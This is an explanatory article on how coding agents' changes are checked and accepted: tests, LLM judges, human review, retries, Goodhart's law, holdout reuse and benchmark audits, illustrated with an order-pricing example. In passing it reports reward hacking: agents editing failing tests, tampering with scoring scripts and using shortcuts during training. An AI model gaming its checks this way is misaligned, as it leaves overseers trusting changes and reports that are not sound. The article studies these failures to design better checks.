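# Feedback signals for AI agents that repeatedly change software

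## How agents change software and what tells them whether a change is good

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, with little or no human input. Developers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, add features and carry out upgrades, often in the same program, one change after another. After each change, a person or an automatic rule decides whether to keep it, based on feedback signals. A feedback signal is any information that the agent, person or rule receives about the quality of a change, such as a test result, a reviewer's comment or a jump in error messages after release.

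At some firms, agents already write most of the code. Anthropic stated in its stock-market prospectus that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter count and reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code.

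The share in public code is lower. It is easiest to count in pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for checking before they are merged into the shared codebase. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks the marks that agents leave on their work, and found them on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in late November. The true share is higher, because some agents leave no mark and some ways of merging remove it.

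### One cycle of change

Consider an order service, a program that works out what each customer of a shop has to pay. It gives 10% off totals of 100 or more:

```python
def order_total(items):
    total = sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.90
    return total
```

The shop now wants to give members a further 5% off. Someone writes down the request and assigns it to an agent. An agent can also start work without a person present. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes automations that start the company's agent on a schedule or whenever someone files a new issue.

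The agent then works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Given the instruction to fix some failing tests, for instance, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read those files, edit them and run the tests again. The output of each step goes back into the model's context, the text it works from, and shapes the next step. For the member discount, the agent searches for the pricing code, reads it, and adds a function:

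```python
def member_total(items):
    total = sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.90
    return total * 0.95
```

It also adds two tests, which check that a member with a basket of 120 pays 102.60 and a member with a basket of 80 pays 76. Both pass, along with every older test. But the agent copied the 10% rule into the new function, when it could have reused the existing rule by writing `return order_total(items) * 0.95`.

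The next step is the pull request, which GitHub's Copilot agent opens early. According to GitHub, the agent plans the work, opens the pull request, writes the code, runs the tests and asks for a review, then keeps revising until the reviewer approves.

An acceptance rule turns one or more feedback signals into a decision to keep or reject a change. A typical rule, described in GitHub's *Managing protected branches*, blocks any pull request that fails its automatic checks or lacks a set number of approving reviews. Under the settings in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check satisfies the rule if its status is successful, neutral or skipped, so a change may get through even if a required check never ran. A project can also choose to have approvals lapse when the code underneath a pull request changes after the review, because the reviewer approved the change as an addition to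 a version of the program that no longer exists.

Some teams require much less before a merge. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which Codex wrote every line of code. Agents review one another's pull requests and revise them until the reviewing agents have no more objections. Human review is optional, and agents often merge their own work. Few checks can block a merge because the team believes that when changes arrive this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This reasoning applies only to mistakes that a person or a later check notices.

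An acceptance rule can err by keeping a bad change (a false accept) or rejecting a good one (a false reject). A stricter rule usually produces fewer false accepts but more false rejects.

The next cycle starts from the merged code, but the next agent will probably know nothing about how that code came about. Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, apart from a file of standing instructions and some saved notes. If the agent that wrote `member_total` had a reason for copying the rule, that reason is lost unless the agent wrote it down.

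### The signals

Teams can use most of the signals below both inside the agent's loop, to guide the next edit, and at the merge, to help decide whether to accept the change. For example, they may use the same test suite for both.

**Automated tests** run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Teams usually have a continuous integration service run them on every pull request. Results take seconds or minutes, or an hour or more for a very large suite. Each run needs only computer time, but somebody has to write the tests and keep them up to date. Tests miss any behaviour that nobody thought to check. Engineers can look for these gaps with methods such as mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code and counts how many the suite catches. Tests also don't check how the code is written. For example, the copied discount and the reused one give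 the same price for every possible basket, so no test of prices could distinguish them.

An agent that can read the tests can write code that passes them but works for little else. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. One defence is a held-out test, which the agent cannot see or run while it works.

**Static analysis** is automatic inspection of code without running it, such as checking for style violations, complexity or duplication. It takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Lopopolo's team uses it heavily, with custom rules on which parts of the program may depend on which others, and with error messages that include repair instructions for the agent. Static analysis cannot establish whether the code does what the shop asked for. Duplication detectors also tend to ignore copies below a minimum length, so they may miss the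 copied discount, which is only a few lines long.

**Evals** suit behaviour that has no single right output. An eval is a set of tasks with a scoring method, used to measure how well a system behaves. If the order service included a chat assistant, the team could score its replies to 200 typical customer questions before and after each change. A run takes minutes or hours and requires paid model calls, and collecting good tasks takes skilled people much longer. The score covers only the questions in the set, and random variation in the replies can hide a small improvement or decline.

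In **human review**, a person reads the proposed change and can ask whether the feature makes sense, whether the design fits the rest of the program and whether a colleague will understand the code next year. The answer takes hours or days, and for most changes this is the most expensive signal. Reviewers mainly read the lines that changed, so `member_total` looks sensible to anyone who does not remember that `order_total` contains the same rule. Reviewers are also short of time. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports the prospectus's figure that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times that of 2024. Anthropic had already described human code review as a new bottleneck before that quarter.

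**LLM judges** are language models used to grade a change or an output. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. A judge can also work inside the agent's loop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a goal feature in which an evaluator model checks a stated condition each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work until it meets the condition or runs out of turns. A verdict takes seconds or minutes and costs far less than an engineer's time. A judge with access to the whole codebase could find an existing discount rule, but it has no access to what the shop's staff agreed in conversation. It may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. Anthropic advises giving the review to a second agent with a fresh context, so that the first agent's reasoning doesn't influence it.

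**Data from live use** includes error logs, response times, sales and complaints. It is the only signal that records what happens to real customers. It can take from minutes to months to arrive, and problems affect customers until then. When fifty changes went out in the same week, it can also be hard to tell which one caused a problem. Teams can collect some of this data earlier. In Lopopolo's project, each agent gets a private running copy of the application, which has its own logs and measurements but no customers. Before anyone merges a change, the agent can use this copy to check, for example, that the service starts in under 800 milliseconds.

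### Defects and structural decay

A low-quality change introduces a defect, or works but makes later changes harder. Anthropic similarly describes good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on.

A defect is a fault in what the program does, and a regression is a defect that breaks something that worked before the change. If the agent had put the extra 5% into `order_total`, customers who are not members would have started paying too little, and the older tests would very likely have failed. Structural decay is growth in duplication, tangled logic and unneeded code that makes software harder to change, even while its tests pass. The copied discount is a small example of structural decay, and it does no harm on the day of the merge.

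Some weeks later, the shop decides to start the 10% discount at 150 instead of 100. Another agent gets the task, finds the rule in `order_total`, changes the number, updates that function's tests and opens a pull request. It does not find the second copy of the rule. The prices for a basket of 120 are now:

| Version of the code | Non-member pays | Member pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before the threshold moves | 108.00 | 102.60 |
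| After, if `member_total` had reused the rule | 120.00 | 114.00 |
| After, with the rule copied | 120.00 | 102.60 |

Members with a basket of 120 still get a discount that the shop has withdrawn. The test from the first cycle checks that a member pays 102.60, so it still passes, and it would fail if the agent corrected the price. If the code had used a single shared rule, the same test would have failed at once, and the agent would have had to find out what members should now pay. Live data doesn't help much either, because nothing crashes and customers rarely report being undercharged.

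Anyone who traces the fault will probably blame the threshold change, since that is where the prices went wrong, but the earlier change made the mistake easy to make. It did not make the mistake inevitable, because a more thorough agent would have searched for every place where the number 100 appears and corrected both. Structural decay makes later defects more likely without making any particular one certain, which is a large part of why it is hard to measure when a change is merged.

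If the shop had intended to set the members' threshold separately, two independent rules would have been the better design, and a reviewer who insisted on a shared rule would have produced a false reject. Whether duplication counts as decay depends partly on changes that nobody has asked for yet. Churn, the share of recently written code that is soon rewritten or deleted, can be counted afterwards, but it is a rough measure because tidying up code also produces churn.

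### Why a series of changes is a different problem

A single change can be judged by whether it does what was requested and leaves everything else working. In a long series, each change also affects how later changes are made and checked. Even with a low rate of false accepts, many bad changes will be in the code after a thousand merges, and they will affect the changes that follow.

Agents imitate the code they find. Lopopolo reports that Codex replicates patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and Anthropic gives the same reason for keeping a codebase clean. If the shop next asks for a student discount, the agent will find two pricing functions, each with its own copy of the 10% rule, and is likely to add a third copy. The next time the threshold changes, the agent will have to update all three copies and may miss one.

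The checks are part of the codebase too. In Lopopolo's project, agents wrote the tests, the continuous integration configuration and the review comments along with the product. A weak test accepted with one change becomes part of the acceptance rule for later changes, as the 102.60 test does in the order service. One can treat the checks as fixed when judging a single change, but over a series of changes they may get better or worse along with the code.

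Frequent runs can also make a bad change harder to undo. Anthropic gives the example of a routine that looks for new bug reports every hour, fixes the bugs and has a judge review the fixes, with no human present. If such a routine merges its own fixes, a bad fix that the judge accepts in the evening can have a dozen further runs on top of it by morning, and undoing it may mean undoing some of their changes too.

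Repeated changes can also improve software, since a later change can remove what an earlier one left behind, and a mistake that someone notices can lead to a permanent check. Lopopolo's team turns review comments and user-reported bugs into documentation, or into rules that a tool enforces on every later change. In the order service, the person who spots the wrong member price could have an agent merge the two copies and add a check that fails if the discount rule appears outside `order_total`. The check would then catch a third copy within seconds, unless a later agent weakened it.

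## Why imperfect checks let bad changes build up

How many bad changes end up in a codebase depends on how often the check errs, and also on how often the agent does. Let g be the chance that a proposed change is good, s the chance that the acceptance rule keeps a good change, and f the chance that it keeps a bad one. Of all proposals, a fraction gs are good and get in, and a fraction (1 − g)f are bad and get in. The share of bad changes among those accepted is therefore:

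(1 − g)f / ((1 − g)f + gs)

Suppose s = 0.95 and f = 0.3, so the rule keeps 95% of good changes but also 30% of bad ones. On easy tasks, where 90% of the agent's proposals are good (g = 0.9), about 3% of the accepted changes are bad. On hard tasks, where only 10% of proposals are good (g = 0.1), about 74% of the accepted changes are bad. If a team gives the agent 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard, and allows one attempt at each, the rule accepts 625 changes. Of these, 150 (24%) are bad, and 135 of the bad changes come from the hard tasks.

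So a test suite can look reliable while a team uses agents for routine upgrades, but become unreliable once the team starts using them for redesigns. The calculation assumes that every change is either good or bad, and that f is the same for both kinds of task. If mistakes on hard tasks are also harder to spot, the true share is above 24%.

### Retries

After the first attempt, 375 of the 1,000 tasks still have no accepted change, and about 85% of those are hard. An agent that works in a loop will try them again:

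| Attempt | Changes accepted | Bad share of these |
|---|---|---|
| First | 625 | 24% |
| Second | 167 | 52% |
| Third | 79 | 69% |
| All attempts, until every task has an accepted change | 1,000 | 39% |

In total, the retries add about 138 good changes and 237 bad ones, even though the agent and the check are no worse on the third attempt than on the first. This happens because the remaining tasks are harder and each new attempt is another chance for a bad change to pass the check.

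Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in experiments on short Python exercises. They drew up to 200 or more solutions per exercise from each language model, checked them with the exercises' original tests, and used a much larger set of tests to determine which were correct. They also describe a mathematical model with easy and hard tasks, like the one above, and fit it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In that fit, 58% of the exercises were easy, and Llama succeeded in 87% of its attempts at the easy exercises and 13% at the hard ones. The original tests passed every correct solution and 25% of the wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives a bad share of 16% after one attempt and 28% after unlimited retries.

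Their main result is that, however many attempts a model gets, its final accuracy cannot exceed the share of correct solutions among those that pass the check. Several weaker models with unlimited attempts would still have done worse than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. When a wrong solution was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The wrong solutions that passed also broke the requested naming and commenting conventions more often than the correct ones did.

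These were models from 2024 or earlier, working on self-contained functions with one fixed check that never rejected a correct solution. Their attempts were independent, whereas a coding agent usually reads the error message before it tries again. The agent may then find the real fault, which raises g, or learn what passes the check, which raises f. The model doesn't establish which effect is larger, but it does give a reason to limit attempts and pass the remaining tasks to a person, since a task that has failed twice is probably hard.

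### Adding a second check

Suppose the team adds a second check with the same error rates and accepts only changes that pass both. If the two checks err independently, s falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and f falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the agent retries until a change passes, the bad share drops from 39% to about 24%. But the two checks also reject nearly 10% of good proposals instead of 5%, and a hard task takes 5.8 attempts on average instead of 2.7.

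Most of this gain disappears if both checks tend to miss the same bad changes. If the second check accepts 65% of the bad changes that passed the first, instead of 30%, the bad share falls only to 34%. If it accepts all of them, the share stays at 39%, and the second check's only effect is to reject more good changes.

Different checks can miss the same errors for several reasons. An agent that misunderstands a request will write the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests. Two LLM judges may run on the same model, and a human reviewer may work from the same incomplete task description as the agent and the judges.

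Few studies measure this overlap directly, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, comes close. The team used a language model to judge whether the tests for a coding task matched the task's instructions, and compared its verdicts with human labels. Taking a majority of five votes from the same model instead of three raised the share of well-matched tasks it identified from 77% to 85%. But the share of tasks it labelled well matched that really were stayed at about 73%. Showing the model some worked examples raised that share to 79%. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark of only 47 well-matched tasks, so a few cases could account for the differences. The results are still what we would expect if extra votes cancel a model's random errors but not its consistent misunderstandings.

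In another experiment, the Qwen team found that AI evaluators sometimes ran a codebase's existing tests when they should have written their own. An evaluator that does this misses whatever those tests miss. A second check is more useful when it draws on different information, such as held-out tests that someone wrote from the original request without seeing the code.

### Selecting the luckiest score

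Eval scores contain random error, so choosing the highest score favours versions whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose an agent produces 20 versions of the order service's chat assistant, each of which would answer 80% of customer questions correctly in the long run. On an eval of 200 questions, the standard deviation of a version's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores is on average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winner scores about 85%. The team then merges a version that is no better than the others and records a five-point improvement.

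A rule that compares only two versions has the same weakness. If a change lowers the true rate from 80% to 78%, the new version will get the higher score about three times in ten, so f is about 0.3 for changes of this size. A lucky score also causes false rejects later. If the current version's recorded score is a lucky 85%, a new version with a true rate of 83% will beat it only about one time in five, so the team will probably reject a real improvement unless it scores the current version again.

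The simplest remedy is to test the winner on fresh questions, where its score will fall back to around 80%. A larger eval also helps, but it would need about 5,600 questions to reduce the amount luck is expected to add to the best of 20 scores to one percentage point. These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. Versions that differ by a few lines will mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so luck creates smaller gaps between their scores, and a question-by-question comparison can detect smaller real differences.

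### Using one held-out set many times

An agent can also fit its work to a held-out set it never sees, because each score reveals something about the contents. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the labels in the training data, kept those that also correlated in the same way in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. The predictor was over 63% accurate on the held-out data but no better than guessing on fresh data. An agent that keeps every edit that raises a held-out score follows much the same procedure.

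A team can limit the damage by limiting how much information the checks return. Dwork and colleagues show that if the agent has already received k bits of feedback from a dataset, the risk that the next result misleads is at most 2^k times the risk with fresh data. On a 200-question eval, a pass or fail verdict reveals one bit, a total score reveals up to about eight, and a list of the failed questions reveals up to 200. Detailed feedback helps the agent fix its mistakes, so a team may want to give it freely on one set of tests and very sparingly on another.

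Their reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, applies this idea. The agent works freely with the training data, and the algorithm compares its training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, the agent learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the agent receives the held-out score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the team needs a new held-out set. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version that returns only yes or no.

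*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule for machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Under this rule, the leaderboard's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas it can grow with the square root of that number if the leaderboard shows every score.

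Used as an acceptance rule, the Ladder keeps a change only if it beats the current version by a clear margin. One variant sets the margin at the standard error of the question-by-question difference between the two versions. If two versions of the assistant disagree on 20 of the 200 questions, the margin is about 2.2 points, so the new version must get at least five more questions right. This standard is lenient, since Blum and Hardt put it at roughly the 0.15 significance level, where about one useless change in seven would pass even if the data were never reused.

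Reusing held-out data does not always do much harm. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who consult the held-out data only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. An agent that submits every edit and keeps any gain, however small, does not follow that practice. The problem grows when several agents share one held-out set, since *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of held-out data the Ladder needs is proportional to the number of accounts.

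All these guarantees assume that the held-out cases are random draws from the same population as the future cases. A sample of real customer questions may come close to meeting this assumption, but hand-written tests usually do not, because people write tests for the cases that occur to them.

### Goodhart's law

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four can affect an acceptance rule:

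| Mechanism | Why the score and the quality come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly the result of large errors | The team merges the luckiest of 20 versions |
| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary code but not for extreme cases | Short functions are easy to read, until an agent splits a program into hundreds of one-line functions |
| Causal | Something else produces both the score and the quality | Careful programmers write many tests, but an agent that adds empty tests does not make the code any better |
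| Adversarial | The agent manipulates the score | The agent edits a failing test |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates the causal kind with answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that grades answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for high grades then yields longer answers that are no better. The Qwen team later observed something similar when training a model to build web pages. When the team graded the pages from source code and screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code to raise its grade. This did not happen when a judge operated the running page.

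Stricter selection can be wasteful or harmful, depending on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true quality and ξ is the error. If both follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare, a high score still points to higher quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality fades among the changes that pass, but their average quality keeps rising. If quality and error are independent and the variance of the error is a third of the variance of the quality, raising the threshold by one point raises average quality by about three quarters of a point.

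When a score has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible, strict selection mostly picks candidates whose scores are high because of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even if a score has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting less than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the largest errors coincide with the lowest quality. The quality of the selected candidates then falls towards its minimum as the selection threshold rises.

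Suppose that one candidate in 100 tampers with the scoring script and gets full marks. A team that picks the best of two candidates has a 2% chance of drawing at least one that cheats, and with 200 candidates the chance is 87%. The theorems do not apply exactly to a test suite, because they describe scores without an upper limit and a test suite has a maximum score. The comparison still suggests that a team should look for exploits before it increases the number of candidates, because more candidates make random error only somewhat worse but make an exploit very likely to win.

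### How structural decay compounds

Structural decay builds up even when every accepted change does what it should. If each change makes the next one take 0.2% more work, a change takes 2.7 times as much work after 500 changes (1.002^500) as it did at the start, and 7.4 times as much after 1,000. Someone reviewing a single change is very unlikely to notice the increase, because it adds only about seven seconds to an hour's work.

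The figure of 2.7 depends on compounding, where each change adds 0.2% of the current cost. If each change instead added 0.2% of the original cost, 500 changes would only double it. There is some reason to expect compounding, because agents can copy the patterns around them, as in the order service. But tangled pricing code does not make the login page harder to change, so a single rate for the whole codebase is probably too simple. Maintenance can also offset the growth. At a compounding rate of 0.2%, one clean-up every 50 changes keeps the cost steady if it cuts the cost by about 9.5%. However, an acceptance rule based only on tests does not reward clean-ups.

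The idea is much older than coding agents. From 1974 on, Meir Lehman and László Belady formulated a series of laws of software evolution. The first is that a program in real use must keep adapting or become less and less satisfactory. The second is that its complexity increases as it changes, unless someone works to maintain or reduce it. In 1996, Lehman added a similar law about declining quality. The laws concern programs that are part of some human activity, such as the order service. Lehman distinguished these from programs whose correctness follows entirely from an exact specification, such as a solver for a chess puzzle.

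Lehman's laws give a direction but no rate, so they neither support nor contradict the 0.2%. The second is also hard to refute, because if complexity doesn't grow, one can always say that somebody must have worked to reduce it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a recent case that fits the pattern. It tested 35 releases of Qwen Code CLI, a program that lets a language model work as a coding agent, and used the same model throughout. The program grew steadily more complex and its consumption of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, nearly doubled, but its success at coding tasks showed no overall improvement. This is one product, and some of its new features may have served purposes that the tasks did not measure. The second law says that complexity grows unless someone works to reduce it, and part of that work may take little effort. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*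 (2026), agents that received complexity scores while they worked concentrated less of the complexity in functions that were already complicated.

Decay also lowers g because it makes later defects more likely. If g falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the bad share rises from 3.4% to 7.3%, even if the check stays the same. Defects left in the code can lower g too. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) gave agents sequences of dependent tasks and found that they rarely completed a task in full once earlier errors had accumulated.

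### Whether a fixed check can stay adequate

The Qwen team assesses feedback signals by three criteria. Scalability means a signal is cheap enough to produce in the quantities needed. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intention it captures. Robustness means it stays correct on unusual or manipulative inputs, and under pressure from an agent that keeps improving. The team thinks most signals meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. LLM judges are scalable and faithful but easier to exploit. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive to use everywhere.

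In the formula, faithfulness determines s and f for ordinary proposals, and robustness determines whether f stays the same as the agent learns what passes. Scalability limits how many changes a team can check. The criteria were developed for training, where a model adjusts to its rewards over many thousands of attempts. An acceptance rule in a software project usually exerts less optimization pressure because the model does not learn from each merge, although retries and selection among many candidates add to that pressure.

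The team concludes from this that no fixed check can remain effective as agents become more capable. The formula alone implies the opposite, because a better agent makes fewer bad proposals, so the bad share falls if s and f stay constant. The check becomes less adequate only if f rises faster than the number of bad proposals falls. For example, if g rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the number of bad proposals halves, and the bad share increases only if f rises from 0.3 to more than 0.63. This could happen if the agent learns to exploit the check, or if its remaining mistakes are much more subtle.

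The team's training runs support part of the claim. With tests as the only reward, the model's pass rate stayed high while more and more of its successes came from shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. When the team added a monitor that penalised these shortcuts, the model solved an average of 61% of tasks without a detected shortcut, compared with 40% when there was no monitor. This shows that the tests alone were inadequate. But the team kept updating the monitor during training and reports no run with a fixed monitor, so the experiment does not show that one would have failed.

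The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of every program. This limits all checks, however capable the agent is, but a check can still avoid false accepts by rejecting whatever it cannot verify, as proof checkers do. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof passing such a checker is correct no matter who wrote it or how many attempts it took. A fixed check could therefore remain adequate indefinitely for software with an exact and complete specification.

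Few programs have such a specification. For programs that people use every day, Lehman's first law gives a different reason to keep changing the checks. The test that expects a member to pay 102.60 became wrong when the shop changed its discount threshold, and this would have happened even if the agent had never improved.

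## How much a passing test suite shows, and how tests can be strengthened

In most projects, tests are the main part of the acceptance rule, so the number of bad changes accepted depends largely on what the tests miss. What they miss is hard to measure because someone has to judge the passing changes by other means. Researchers have asked open-source maintainers to review passing changes, and have also written extra tests to check them.

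### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue that a developer has already fixed. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. A grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass with the patch, and the rest check that the patch broke nothing else.

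In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared this grader's results with the judgement of maintainers, who decide what a project merges. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that agents wrote for 95 of the tasks. The agents used five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

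The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had originally merged. METR treated 68% as the best result a model could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

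The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue and others broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour cannot detect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often, but more of its patches were rejected for code quality. GPT-5 had more quality problems than the Anthropic models.

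Maintainers may have rejected some patches over minor details, so METR also tried a looser standard that counted any patch a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the tests.

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The maintainers worked without the project's automatic checks and knew the patches had passed a grader. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this trend largely disappears when only the best model at each date is included. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to current agents.

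### Evidence from stronger checks and newer models

Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) wrote additional tests for the same benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One task concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would fail if the password were a number. Reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether a patch had to handle numeric passwords, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention them. If other added tests are similarly demanding, the true share of incorrect patches is somewhat below 19.8%.

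A different method is to remove part of a working patch and see whether any test fails. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) did this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* with 6,728 passing patches from 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified, and with the developers' own patches. When they undid the 1,317 blocks of code in the human patches one at a time, the tests still passed for 33% of the blocks. After they added scripts that called the changed code and compared its output, only 3% of the blocks had no detectable purpose. So nearly a third of the blocks in the human patches did something that the benchmark's tests did not check.

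In the average agent patch, 11% of the code blocks were not needed to pass the tests, compared with 14% in the average human patch. But 89% of these unneeded agent blocks changed the program's behaviour, for example by suppressing an error on inputs similar to the tested ones. When Goel and colleagues add their scripts, the comparison with developers reverses, and agents do 4.5 points worse. However, this stricter check is bound to favour developers because it uses the developer's behaviour as its standard.

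The FrontierCode benchmark tries to include what maintainers care about. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built it with developers from 36 open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The criteria cover behaviour, the agent's own tests, the size of the change and code quality. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

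In one task, the agent had to change a program so that every warning went through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8's patch used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly to the error output. The result looks the same now, but if anyone later changes where the function writes, the first line will go to a different place from the rest. The patch failed because a maintainer had required correct use of the function for merging.

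Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks than the previous version and gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the agent should fix both. The agent in the order service failed to do this. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, and scored 54.6% on the previous version. Each score combines correctness with quality, so it cannot be compared directly with METR's figure of one half. Both results indicate that passing tests is a lower standard than being fit to merge, and FrontierCode extends this finding to models a year newer than those METR tested.

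### Tests that reject good changes

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified by filtering out tasks with unfair tests. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark.

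In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to show type hints in a diagram, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task was based on a patch that fixed three issues, and its description covered only one of them, but its tests checked all three.

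OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these tasks broken, and a review by human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unusable and has withdrawn its recommendation. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review found them in 4.1%.

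METR found far fewer false rejects than OpenAI. It checked patches that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of 27 tasks. The sample was small and not random, but the results should also differ because METR and OpenAI examined different kinds of failures. METR's patches came partly from older models, which often fail because their code is wrong. OpenAI selected tasks that a stronger model kept failing, and flawed tests will be common among those.

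The same thing happens inside a project. In the earlier example, 95% of good changes and 30% of bad ones pass the tests. If half of the agent's changes are good, only 7% of the rejected changes are good. If 90% of its changes are good, that share rises to 39%. Checking whether a failing test is itself wrong therefore becomes more worthwhile as agents improve.

### Why both errors matter in a loop

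False rejects also raise the share of accepted changes that are bad. In the earlier example, where the agent was right 90% of the time, that share was 3.4%. If the tests accepted only half of the good changes instead of 95%, it would be 6.3%, because fewer good changes would get in while the number of bad ones stayed the same. Adding strict tests to reduce false accepts can therefore increase the share of bad changes if those tests also reject many good ones.

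An agent also reads the error message and changes its code in response. In the order service, an agent that merges the two copies of the discount rule corrects the member price, but the outdated test that expects 102.60 then fails. If the agent is told to make all tests pass, it may well bring back the old discount for members. The suite then passes, but the false reject has caused the agent to undo a correct change.

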